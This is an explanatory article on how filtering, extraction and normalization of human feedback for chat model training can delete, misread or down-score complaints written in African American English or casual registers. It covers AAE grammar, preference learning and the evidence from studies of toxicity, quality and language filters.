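# Dialect and register bias in cleaning and normalizing human feedback for language models

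## Human feedback, dialect and register: the background

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human feedback: ratings, comparisons between answers, written comments, and the complaints and corrections that people type during a conversation. This feedback includes spam, duplicates, stray clicks and careless labels, so developers clean it before training. They filter messages, discard labels they distrust, and sometimes rewrite what people typed into standard spelling and grammar, which is called normalization. But many people do not write standard English. They may use a dialect, which is a variety of the language tied to a region or social group, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and sounds. They may also be writing in a casual or angry register, where register means the way a person's language changes with the situation. A cleaning step that treats either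 as noise can remove or distort what those people said.

Take a constructed example. A user has asked a chatbot to keep track of her appointments, and after yet another wrong answer she types a complaint in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use:

> It be mixing up my dates. I been told it my appointment on Friday, and it don't never fix nothing. This answer wrong.

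In standard English, the user is saying that the chatbot regularly mixes up her dates, that she told it long ago that the appointment is on Friday, that it never fixes anything, and that this answer is wrong. A developer should want this message because it reports a recurring fault, shows that the user has already corrected the chatbot, and rejects a particular answer.

Filters process the message first and may delete it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, cites findings that language identifiers work less well on AAE and that toxicity detectors score tweets with AAE features as more offensive than tweets without them. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), developers' filters already remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about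 minority people from training data. If filters delete this message, the fault goes unreported, and the cleaned dataset has no record of the report.

Suppose the message survives and a rewriting step turns it into "It is mixing up my dates. I've been told my appointment is on Friday." The user meant that the chatbot habitually mixes up dates and that they had told it about the appointment, but the new version means that the chatbot is mixing up dates now and that somebody else told the user about the appointment. A later grammar check would pass the new version because it is fluent.

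A message may also keep its original wording but count for less. It may get a lower quality score because of its grammar, or the model that scores answers during training may handle AAE badly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such scoring models in *Rejected Dialects*. On average, the models' accuracy at predicting human choices was about four percentage points lower when software had converted the text to AAE.

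Deletion, changed meaning and lower scores are separate harms, and fixing one can cause another. For example, rewriting the complaint might keep a toxicity filter from deleting it but change its meaning.

### What counts as feedback, and how training uses it

The most common form of feedback is a comparison. A person sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with eight points and no tie, though the developers still reduced each response to which answer was preferred for training. Ratings score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, and a team can turn them into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower one. Ordinary users press thumbs up or thumbs down. Paid labelers can attach notes, and some training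 methods use written feedback directly. Complaints and corrections typed during a chat are the least tidy kind, because they aren't marked as feedback and someone has to find them first.

Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets behind the most popular models, and that teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot see what a company discarded or who wrote it, which is why so much of the evidence on dialect comes from related settings such as web-text filters and public test sets.

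The basic unit of training is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. The preferred answer need not be right. It only has to beat the other one. From many such pairs a developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score and, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, puts it, serves as a proxy objective for the training that follows. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which 1Cademy's *Bradley-Terry Model for Pairwise Preference Probability* sets out and which fits on one line:

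P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score of an answer to the given prompt. If both answers have the same score, the chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points higher it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

Only the difference between the scores affects the ranking, so if a reward model took the same amount off every answer to an AAE prompt, the ranking of those answers would not change. The deduction does harm when it applies to only one of the answers being compared, or when a team uses the raw score as a cut-off for what to keep.

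Developers then train the chat model on preferences in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In the formula above, r(A) becomes a multiple of log[π(A) / π_ref(A)], where π(A) is the probability of answer A under the model being trained and π_ref(A) is its probability under the frozen copy.

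In either procedure, the complaint about the appointments would probably become a label marking the answer as the worse one, or part of the conversation leading up to a later answer. It would rarely be used as text for the model to imitate. Cleaning therefore mostly affects which pairs exist, what context they include, and which answer in each pair is labeled as better.

### Telling dialect from register and from error

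The distinctions are easy to draw in principle. "He nice" is dialect, because AAE speakers share the construction and use it according to consistent rules. "pls fix this asap!!!" is register, and the same person may write to a bank in full sentences. "Appiontment" is a typing error, which the writer would correct on a second look. "I have thirty years", for "I am thirty", is a learner's error influenced by another language. These categories can also occur together. People can write formally in AAE or angrily in standard English, and they can make typos in both.

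A single message rarely contains enough information to distinguish dialect from learner error. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gathered informal writing in ten varieties of English, including personal letters, text messages and Reddit posts, and found 19 Kenyan English letters that leave out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay". Many learners of English drop articles too. The Kenyan sentence is dialect because a community shares the pattern, which the text alone doesn't show.

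*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar tweets in AAE were to human rewrites in standard English. The pairs averaged 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. Standard tweets with randomly swapped or inserted characters averaged about 0.95 against their originals, so by this measure AAE differs more from standard English than mildly mistyped text does. Heavier damage reversed that order, with similarity falling to 0.84 when more characters were deleted. When software generated the AAE by rule, similarity to standard English rose above 0.98, higher than in any typo condition. This suggests that AAE as people write it differs from standard English by more than a handful of grammar rules, or that the human rewriters changed more than grammar. In either case, tests that rely on generated dialect may understate how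 difficult real AAE is for models.

The filters in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, can remove prompts they were not designed to exclude. One keeps only English text and scientific notation, but because it works on character codes, it removes prompts containing emoji, a mark of casual register, along with those in other scripts. Another discards prompts containing "you are" or "you're" to exclude instructions that give the model a role to play. It would remove an irritated "you're wrong again" but not the AAE "you wrong again". A further step uses the same embedding model as Yang to group prompts whose similarity reaches 0.70, and keeps one from each group. AAE prompts and their standard counterparts have an average similarity of 0.92, so this step would normally treat a pair as duplicates and remove one.

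Detectors built to find dialect also make mistakes. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, ran pattern-based recognisers over WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A panel of experts checked 18 of the flagged requests and confirmed three. In model-written replies, the recognisers did worst on multiple negation, where the panel rejected all four hits it examined. That is understandable, because standard English also allows sentences like "I can't just do nothing".

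The rarity of AAE features makes this worse. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the English opening messages in WildChat contain one. If a detector caught all of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other messages, roughly nine in ten of its flags would still be false. A team therefore cannot learn how its cleaning treats AAE speakers just by counting the messages a detector flags in its logs.

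### The rules of African American English

AAE is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Linguists have studied its grammar since the 1960s. Four of its features appear in the complaint about the appointments. The examples below come from the *Survey chapter* on AAE and its companion entry, *African American English/Uses of the habitual marker*, in the online Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS), and from ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, which draws on recorded speech.

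| Feature | Example | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | She be telling people she eight. | She is always telling people she is eight. |
| Omitted copula (the linking verb *be*) | He nice. | He is nice. |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |
| Remote-past *been* | Sue BIN sung. | Sue sang a long time ago. |

Each of these features follows rules, and speakers notice when someone breaks them. Habitual *be* marks something that recurs. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because the pattern recurs from church to church. APiCS gives "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" as ungrammatical, because the location of a single pool doesn't recur. The *be* in the first sentence therefore cannot be a careless *is* or *are*.

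AAE speakers can omit the copula where standard English has *is* or *are*, but never where it has *am*. ORAAL gives "I coming over" as something an AAE speaker could not say. APiCS adds that speakers almost always keep the verb in *it's* too. A program that inserts missing verbs would treat "he coming over" and "I coming over" alike, although the first follows AAE grammar and the second must come from a slip, a learner or some other variety. Even where omission is allowed, the same speaker may say both "Sue runnin" and "Sue is runnin".

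In negative concord, several negative words together express one negation instead of cancelling out. ORAAL notes that many vernacular dialects of American English besides AAE have this feature, though AAE can spread the negation over more than one clause.

Remote-past *been* is the hardest of the four for a text pipeline. "Sue BIN singing" means either that she began singing long ago and is still singing, or that she took up the habit long ago and still sings now and then. With a past-tense verb, as in "Sue BIN sung", the whole event happened long ago. In speech, stress distinguishes the word from ordinary unstressed *been*, so linguists write it in capitals. People typing to a chatbot usually don't capitalize it, so "I been told it my appointment on Friday" looks very much like a standard passive with a word missing. That resemblance produced the faulty rewrite above.

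AAE can use a small word before the verb to express what standard English expresses with an adverb (*always*, *a long time ago*). A reader who takes that word for a mistake loses the information in it.

### Standard language ideology and the word "noise"

Kou and colleagues define standard language ideology as the view that one variety is correct and the others are errors. Linguists do not accept this view as a description of language. Fleisig and colleagues quote the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, who calls the standard an "abstracted, idealized, homogeneous spoken language" that institutions impose from above and model on writing, and they add that no real community speaks it. The ideology still has consequences, because beliefs about a variety become beliefs about its speakers. Blodgett and colleagues cite research showing that AAE speakers are penalized for their language at school, when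 looking for housing, and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony.

Sociolinguists also hold that variants carry social meaning. "He nice" and "He's nice" state the same fact, but a listener can infer something from the choice between them about the speaker and the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015) describes speakers as having agency because they choose among the forms they know to present themselves in a certain way. Someone who writes AAE to a chatbot and standard English to a landlord has made such a choice. Normalization usually defaults to the standard variety and a formal register, and *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) argues that it therefore erases this social meaning from the text.

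Speakers' agency makes bias harder to measure, because if speakers choose their forms, a form is only loosely tied to an identity. Neither a habitual *be* nor a message in standard English proves whether its writer is Black. A dialect detector measures language, so it can't establish how many writers belong to a group.

Engineers have long called non-standard text "noisy" and normalized it before processing, because taggers and parsers built on edited prose do badly on other varieties. Blodgett and colleagues ask whether "good" language might simply mean language that existing systems handle easily. Lutgen and colleagues go further, calling variation the foundation of language and correctness a later product of standardization.

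The objection is sound, but some of what engineers call noise really is noise, such as the misspelling "appiontment". Whether the writer would accept the correction is a more useful test than distance from the standard. The woman who wrote the complaint would presumably be glad of "appointment", but she would have good reason to object to "I've been told".

### Where dialect enters preference data

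In a typical preference pair, a person writes the prompt and models write both answers, so dialect comes in mainly through the prompt. Mire and colleagues applied a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE, based on tweets matched to the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. Prompts in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, scored 0.12, and the answers scored 0.06. Averages across the public preference datasets behind the reward models they studied ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, whereas AAE that people wrote or spoke scored 0.39. The classifier is crude, since the same RewardBench prompts rose only to 0.15 after software converted them to AAE. The gap between prompts and answers is therefore best read as evidence that the prompts are closer to AAE, but not as a measure of how much closer.

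Kou and colleagues find the same scarcity with a different method. Their recognisers, which cover several varieties, flagged 0.81% of the prompts in the preference data for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu-3, both open models. The true shares are probably lower, given how often the recognisers wrongly flagged real requests. Some of the scarcity may arise because users avoid dialect when they write to a system. Mire and colleagues cite interview studies in which AAE speakers describe shifting towards mainstream English in advance to get better results.

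The answers contain hardly any dialect, although models can produce it. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of their natural rate when Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, and at under 1% without that request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it tested favour standard American English even when the user writes in AAE. But the deployed chatbots that Kou and colleagues tried answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

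People write all the comments and complaints, so dialect should be far more common there than in the answers, though none of these studies counts how often it appears. If so, normalizing the answers in a preference dataset would change little for dialect speakers, and almost any loss to them would come from normalizing the prompts, comments and complaints.

How much dialect speakers lose from normalization is unknown. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on feedback as people wrote it and the other on the same feedback after normalization, and compare how well they serve dialect speakers. Repeated searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that does this. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, does acknowledge that automated cleaning may introduce biases or remove minority viewpoints.

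Two experiments come close to testing how cleaning feedback affects preference learning. Kou and colleagues re-ran DPO on a small open model from a fixed starting point, adding pairs in which an AAE or Singlish answer was preferred to its standard version, with matched controls. This is the right design, but it varies the answers rather than the cleaning of people's messages. Lutgen and colleagues varied the cleaning by training text classifiers on standard, non-standard and combined versions of the same Luxembourgish data. They found large differences in performance, and combining the two versions improved results. However, their classifiers do not learn from preferences.

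The missing experiment would also be hard to run on ordinary logs. At the WildChat rate, 100,000 conversations would yield about 120 opening messages with an AAE feature, and most of those would be requests with no feedback. A team would have to recruit AAE speakers and ask them for feedback.

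## Finding feedback in conversations and recording who gave it

Chat logs mix typed complaints with requests for recipes and essays. To find the complaints, developers can have a language model label each user turn as a new request, a rephrasing of the last one, a correction, a request for clarification or praise. Complaints the model fails to recognise never reach the cleaning steps.

### How often users give feedback

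In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a dataset of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

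Praise is rare, they suggest, because satisfied users often just leave. Re-attempts with feedback average 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests, and make up 83% of what users type after the fifth turn.

The 26.51% includes both complaints and requests that may not be complaints. One user wrote "i said 2000 + word" after getting an essay that was too short. Another wrote "give me 20 more make them creative", but may have liked the first twenty ideas well enough. These figures depend heavily on how feedback is defined and who labels it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second turns they took from WildChat. In Jin and colleagues' figures, re-attempts and praise together make up only about 45% of all follow-up messages.

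As of 2025, models were also not very good at finding feedback in conversations. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations to label, it found 35.9% of the turns that people had marked as feedback, and 61.1% of the turns it flagged were correct. Nobody has measured whether it misses more feedback in African American English. It might, because extraction prompts tend to illustrate complaints with phrases like "You are wrong" rather than "you wrong".

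Another problem is that Jin and colleagues' prompt gives the labeling model the user's first request and the current one, but not the answer in between. Suppose a user asks a question in AAE, gets a useless answer, and asks again in standard English. The second request is good evidence that the chatbot failed to understand AAE. But a model given the same request twice could easily label the second as a re-attempt without feedback, and Jin and colleagues build their corrected answers only from re-attempts with feedback. They did not look at dialect, so it is unknown how often this happens.

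### A pipeline from 2026, step by step

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a fuller procedure. They start from ShareLM, a collection of open chat datasets, and keep only the English conversations. A model then reads each whole conversation, including the answers, and pulls out the user turns that fit one of five patterns:

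- **Repeat or rephrase:** the user makes the same request again because the assistant failed to address it.
- **Make aware with correction:** "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday."
- **Make aware without correction:** "That is incorrect."
- **Ask for clarification:** "Are you sure?"
- **Positive feedback:** "Great, thanks."

The first four are negative. The pipeline drops the fifth, praise, because the experiments are about repairing faulty answers. Liu and colleagues give another reason to be wary of praise. The prompts preceding it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. But dropping praise removes any message in which an AAE speaker says that the model understood them.

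A second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then decides whether each remaining piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added this step because some complaints were only personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Under the filter's instructions, feedback is relevant if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety issue or missing crucial information. It is irrelevant if it is a matter of taste, such as "I don't like your tone", or depends on the user's circumstances. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback.

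### Could the filter discard complaints about dialect?

In the complaint about the appointments, the Friday appointment is specific to this user, which counts towards discarding the message. But the first sentence, "It be mixing up my dates", describes a fault that other users would share, and the habitual *be* marks it as recurring. A model that treats *be* as a careless error for *is* would classify the complaint as being about one mistake with one appointment. The filter might therefore keep "It regularly mixes up my dates" and discard the AAE sentence that means the same.

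Complaints about language itself are at even greater risk of being excluded. "Why you talking to me like a lawyer" is about tone, which the instructions list as irrelevant. "Quit fixing how I talk" could look like a matter of taste, but it points to an error if the chatbot has been changing what the user meant.

All of this is inference, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not measure dialect. They asked a human annotator to check 165 of the filter's outputs, and the annotator marked 86.1% as correct. But the annotator worked from the same definitions as the model, including the example about tone, so the check can only show how well the model applied those definitions, not whether they suit dialect speakers.

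The rule is also defensible. Most people who ask a question in AAE would benefit from a model that understands AAE, so a careful judge who asked what would help "another user asking the same question" should keep a complaint about a misreading. And some requests, such as one user's request for replies in AAE, should apply only to the person who made them.

A team could check with fairly little effort whether its feedback filter treats dialects differently by running a paired-text test, which compares how a system handles the same content in two language varieties. Speakers of African American English (AAE) would write a few hundred complaints in both AAE and standard English, and the team would count how often the filter keeps one version and discards the other. The complaints should be about tone and wording as well as facts.

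Part of the trouble is that one verdict covers the whole message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into components and compare each one with the original task. Write V(x) for the set of responses that fully satisfy task x, and V(x; c) for those that also satisfy component c of the feedback. Then:

- c is a **Fix** if V(x; c) = V(x), so that every valid response must satisfy it;
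- c is a **Spec** if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, so that it picks out some valid responses over others;
- c is **Null** if it is ambiguous, conflicts with the task or raises a separate request.

The model learns Fixes as default behaviour and learns nothing from Nulls. A second set of trained weights learns when a Spec applies. If the user had given the date earlier in the conversation, "Friday" would be a Fix. A request for plainer wording would usually be a Spec, so the method would use both. This seems to suit dialect speakers better than a filter that keeps or discards the whole message. But the model that splits the message still has to interpret it correctly, and misreading *be* would do the same damage here.

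### Whether the feedback is worth extracting

Losing some typed complaints matters mainly if models can learn from them. The two main studies differ on whether they can and on how to measure it.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for conversations in which the user had complained, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on answers of each kind from 20,000 conversations. With WildChat data, models trained on the answers that took the complaint into account did better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. Vicuna-7B rose from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral-7B from 5.77 to 6.32. They did worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, and Mistral-7B fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench users already state exactly what they want, and a model trained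 to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the usual evaluation is at fault. Without training any models, they asked existing ones to repair 1,000 real answers, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when another model judged the two repaired answers side by side, it more often chose the one written without the complaint. Even when the larger model had fixed the problem only with the complaint, the judge chose that answer just 34% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the judge favoring stylistic polish.

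Their figures for real conversations are shaky, though. A model decided whether each issue had gone away, and its agreement with a human annotator had a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for errors the researchers had planted in good answers, so those results are more reliable. The smaller model fixed 49% of the planted errors with no feedback and 81% when the feedback explained the fix. It still fixed about 60% when the feedback said only that something was wrong, so even "This answer wrong" would have some value by itself.

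The simulated users in that experiment typed short, casual messages because the instructions asked for "slightly lazy" feedback, with sample messages like "Other way around, X causes Y." So the experiment covers casual register to some extent, but not dialect.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on rewritten answers improved results on their user-based evaluation by 2.5 points without filtering and by 23.4 points with it. A team worried about dialect bias therefore could not switch the filters off without losing most of the improvement. But the filtering used a reward model, the kind of scoring model that Mire and colleagues found less accurate on AAE, and discarded any rewrite that scored below the original answer. If the reward model wrongly scores a rewrite that corrects a misunderstanding of an AAE speaker below the original, the correction is lost, and the cleaned data contains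 no sign of it.

### People who change their English before they type

Some dialect never reaches the log because its speakers have learned not to use it with machines. The best evidence concerns speech. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users of voice technology kept a diary for two weeks, and 28 reported changing how they spoke to be understood. The researchers recruited people who already attributed errors to the way they talk, so the share is probably lower among AAE speakers generally.

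In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a non-random sample of 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites in the United States. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 50 of 86 said they changed the way they speak or switched varieties when a system failed to recognise them. "I put on my white voice when I use it," said a participant from the Gulf Coast. In the same Atlanta group, 41 people said they responded to failures by giving up on the technology, and people who have stopped using a product send no feedback about it.

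There is much less evidence for typed chat. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) reports interviews with 13 Black users of writing tools. One of them described a colleague who texts in AAE but did not feel comfortable using it with ChatGPT. This is second-hand testimony about one person, but it fits the interview studies that Mire and colleagues cite. Other participants went on using AAE in texts to friends and complained that autocorrect kept changing it. A phone can normalize a message before the developer's server receives it, so the "original" text in the log may already have been corrected.

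*Mind the Gap* (2025), by Zhang and Yu at Amazon, points the other way. It compared the messages that users sent to human agents with those they sent to chatbots. A model scored the messages to humans 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, while clarity, emotional intensity and the amount of useful information hardly differed. People seem to write more casually to chatbots, but that is a change of register, and someone can drop "please" and full stops while still avoiding habitual *be*. The paper gives no breakdown by dialect, so it doesn't settle whether AAE speakers use more or less AAE with chatbots.

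If AAE speakers do switch to standard English when writing to a model, the switch may become a habit. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed the phrasing of 7,955 WildChat users across about 140,000 conversations. Users settled into a few ways of wording requests within a handful of sessions, and the patterns they used early on came back 5 to 50 times more often than others. The arrival of GPT-4 prompted some new experimenting. The study is correlational and does not measure dialect. If switching works the same way, though, many AAE speakers would keep writing standard English even after the model could interpret AAE correctly.

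A low share of African American English (AAE) in a team's logs is poor evidence that few AAE speakers use its product, or that those who do are satisfied.

### What company researchers publish

The paper by Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describes its filters in unusual detail. It excludes prompts that WildChat's metadata marks as non-English, keeps users with between 3 and 100 conversations, discards conversations of more than 10 turns, and uses a language model to pick out the users who give "meaningful feedback". The corrected answers in the main experiment come from 1,268 users. The paper gives all the thresholds but not the number of people each rule removed. Two of the rules could plausibly exclude dialect speakers disproportionately: the three-conversation minimum, which drops anyone who gave up after a bad start, and the language model's selection of users. This was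 a research experiment on public data, and Meta's production pipeline may be quite different.

Zhang and Yu say that privacy prevents them from releasing their data or code, and they publish only relative differences between scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues release their code and data and print their full prompts, so an outsider could run the paired-text test on their filter. They describe their two annotators' experience and expertise in code and mathematics, but they don't say which varieties of English the annotators know. That would affect whether the annotators could judge if a verdict on an AAE complaint was correct.

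None of the three papers breaks its results down by dialect.

### The record to make before cleaning

A team can make such a breakdown possible for its own data by starting a record for each piece of feedback at the moment of extraction, before any filter runs. For the complaint about the appointments it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Typed in chat, after the assistant gave the wrong day; earlier turns attached |
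| Language background | Not volunteered |
| Original text | It be mixing up my dates. I been told it my appointment on Friday, and it don't never fix nothing. This answer wrong. |
| Extraction label | Make aware with correction; model and prompt version |
| "All users" filter | Irrelevant: "concerns the user's own appointment"; model and prompt version |
| Later changes | None so far |

The source of feedback matters because typed complaints, thumbs-downs and paid comparisons go through different steps, which leave out different people. The earlier turns should be kept with the feedback, since without them nobody can check, for example, whether the user had already given the date.

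People should report their own language background, because a detector run over the text would miss every AAE speaker who had switched to standard English and would wrongly flag others. The team can ask an optional question about the varieties of English somebody uses at home and with friends, explain why it is asking, and store the answer apart from the account. Many people may be willing to help. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve recognition of diverse dialects, though the figure in Atlanta was 61.9%. Most entries will still be blank, and the team should never treat a blank as "standard English speaker" by default.

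The team should never overwrite the original text. Each later step adds an entry with the tool, its version, the new text or label, and the reason. This matters most for rewriting, because changing a verb can change the meaning, and the two versions may get different sentiment labels. With the original, the team can undo a bad rewrite or show both versions to a speaker of African American English.

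Researchers also need to keep a record of discarded messages for as long as the privacy terms allow. Without it, they can't calculate a group's retention rate, which is the share of its messages kept after a given step.

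## Filtering messages by language, toxicity and quality

After recording the extracted feedback, a team can filter it. The standard filters come from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge collections of web pages that developers have already sorted by language, toxicity and quality. Some of these filters also run on conversations, like the English-only rules that Don-Yehiya and colleagues and Jin and colleagues applied. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers on Google's free toxicity classifier and found 29 that used it to remove text from data for training or aligning language models.

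The tests of these filters on dialect use web pages, tweets and image prompts rather than feedback.

### How the filters work

A **language identifier** compares the letter sequences in a text with those common in each language and returns a score for English, and the developer picks a cut-off. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the cut-offs behind several well-known datasets, which range from 0.50 for the data of Meta's LLaMA to 0.99 for C4, a widely used collection of web pages. These two used different identifiers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. This filter is a bigger risk for people who spell the way they speak. A message with "dat", "finna" and "tryna" in it may score low because such spellings are rare in edited text, and a short message gives the identifier few letters to work with. The complaint about the appointments would probably pass because every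 word in it is in a standard dictionary, even though its grammar is non-standard.

A **blocklist** deletes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4's list is mostly sexual vocabulary. It doesn't match grammatical features, so it can harm dialect speakers only if they use listed words more often than other writers, for example as slang, everyday swearing or reclaimed slurs.

**Toxicity classifiers** learn from comments that people have labeled toxic or harmless. If features of AAE are more common in the comments labeled toxic, the classifier can learn to treat those features as signs of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed Perspective API, a Google service that closes at the end of 2026. It scores each text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Its users choose their own cut-off, often 0.7, and many papers don't report it.

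**Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | preceding words))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words. One common version uses a simple model trained on Wikipedia that predicts each word from only the four before it. Developers keep the third or two-thirds of texts with the lowest perplexity, which removes a fixed share of any collection, however good it is.

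A single dialect feature raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. Suppose the model gives most words a probability of 1 in 50 but gives the habitual *be* in "It be mixing up my dates" only 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of that six-word sentence rises from 50 to about 108. In a 300-word text, one equally improbable word would raise the perplexity to only about 51.

**Quality classifiers** learn to tell trusted text from ordinary web text. GPT-3's classifier used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that a filter modelled on Wikipedia will mainly keep semi-formal standard American English written in the third person. Such classifiers can also rely on features that have little to do with quality, and *Removing Noise,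 not Finding Gold* (2025) reports text length as one of them.

### The first warnings

Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. Blodgett and O'Connor reported in 2017 that language identifiers did worse on tweets in African American English (AAE). In 2019 Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used hate-speech datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same tendency that year with five datasets. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues reported that C4's blocklist disproportionately removed text in AAE.

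In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas, scored higher. But each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point, and all the social factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study did not measure dialect, so it supports claims about class and place more than claims about AAE.

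Gururangan and colleagues also found reason to doubt that the filter measures quality. It gave similar scores to news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites, which they sorted by what the owners wrote on their "about" pages. They found that language identifiers can miss English from parts of the world where it isn't the main language, partly because developers assume that a page contains only one language. The same assumption could affect feedback from people who mix English with another language in one message.

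### AAE in twelve web collections

The fullest study of AAE and filtering is *Data Caricatures*, by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025). They ran the tweet-based classifier that Mire and colleagues also used on 12 mostly English pretraining collections, and counted the documents it labeled as AAE. The share was 0.007% in RedPajama, 0.07% in C4 and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational pages included as a baseline.

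A low share of AAE in a filtered corpus may only mean that the source web pages contained little of it. C4 allows a better test because it exists with and without its blocklist. The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents, 447,032 of them labeled AAE, while the version with it has 365 million, 280,604 of them labeled AAE. The blocklist therefore removed about 37% of the documents labeled AAE and about 8% of all documents. These figures are rough because the classifier makes many mistakes on web pages, but the gap is large.

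Deas and colleagues then used a second tool to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE and found that all of them became rarer after blocklist filtering. The omitted copula, as in "he nice", was the most common feature in the unfiltered version and far less prominent in the filtered one, though they show this drop only in a chart, without giving a number. A list of words cannot detect a missing verb, so those sentences must have disappeared because a listed word appeared somewhere on the same page. A team that discards a whole conversation over one swear word would lose harmless sentences in the same way.

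Deas and colleagues took documents from RedPajama-v2 that a dialect classifier confidently labeled as African American English (AAE) and an equal number it labeled as white-aligned English. They ran 16 filters on both sets, including language identifiers, toxicity and quality classifiers, a perplexity filter, and language models prompted to rate quality. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAE documents lower average scores, which makes those documents more likely to be removed.

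The study doesn't show how much more likely this is, because it compares average scores rather than the shares of documents that fall below a real cut-off. The documents also differed in length as well as dialect. The AAE ones were about a third shorter on average, and some filters are sensitive to length.

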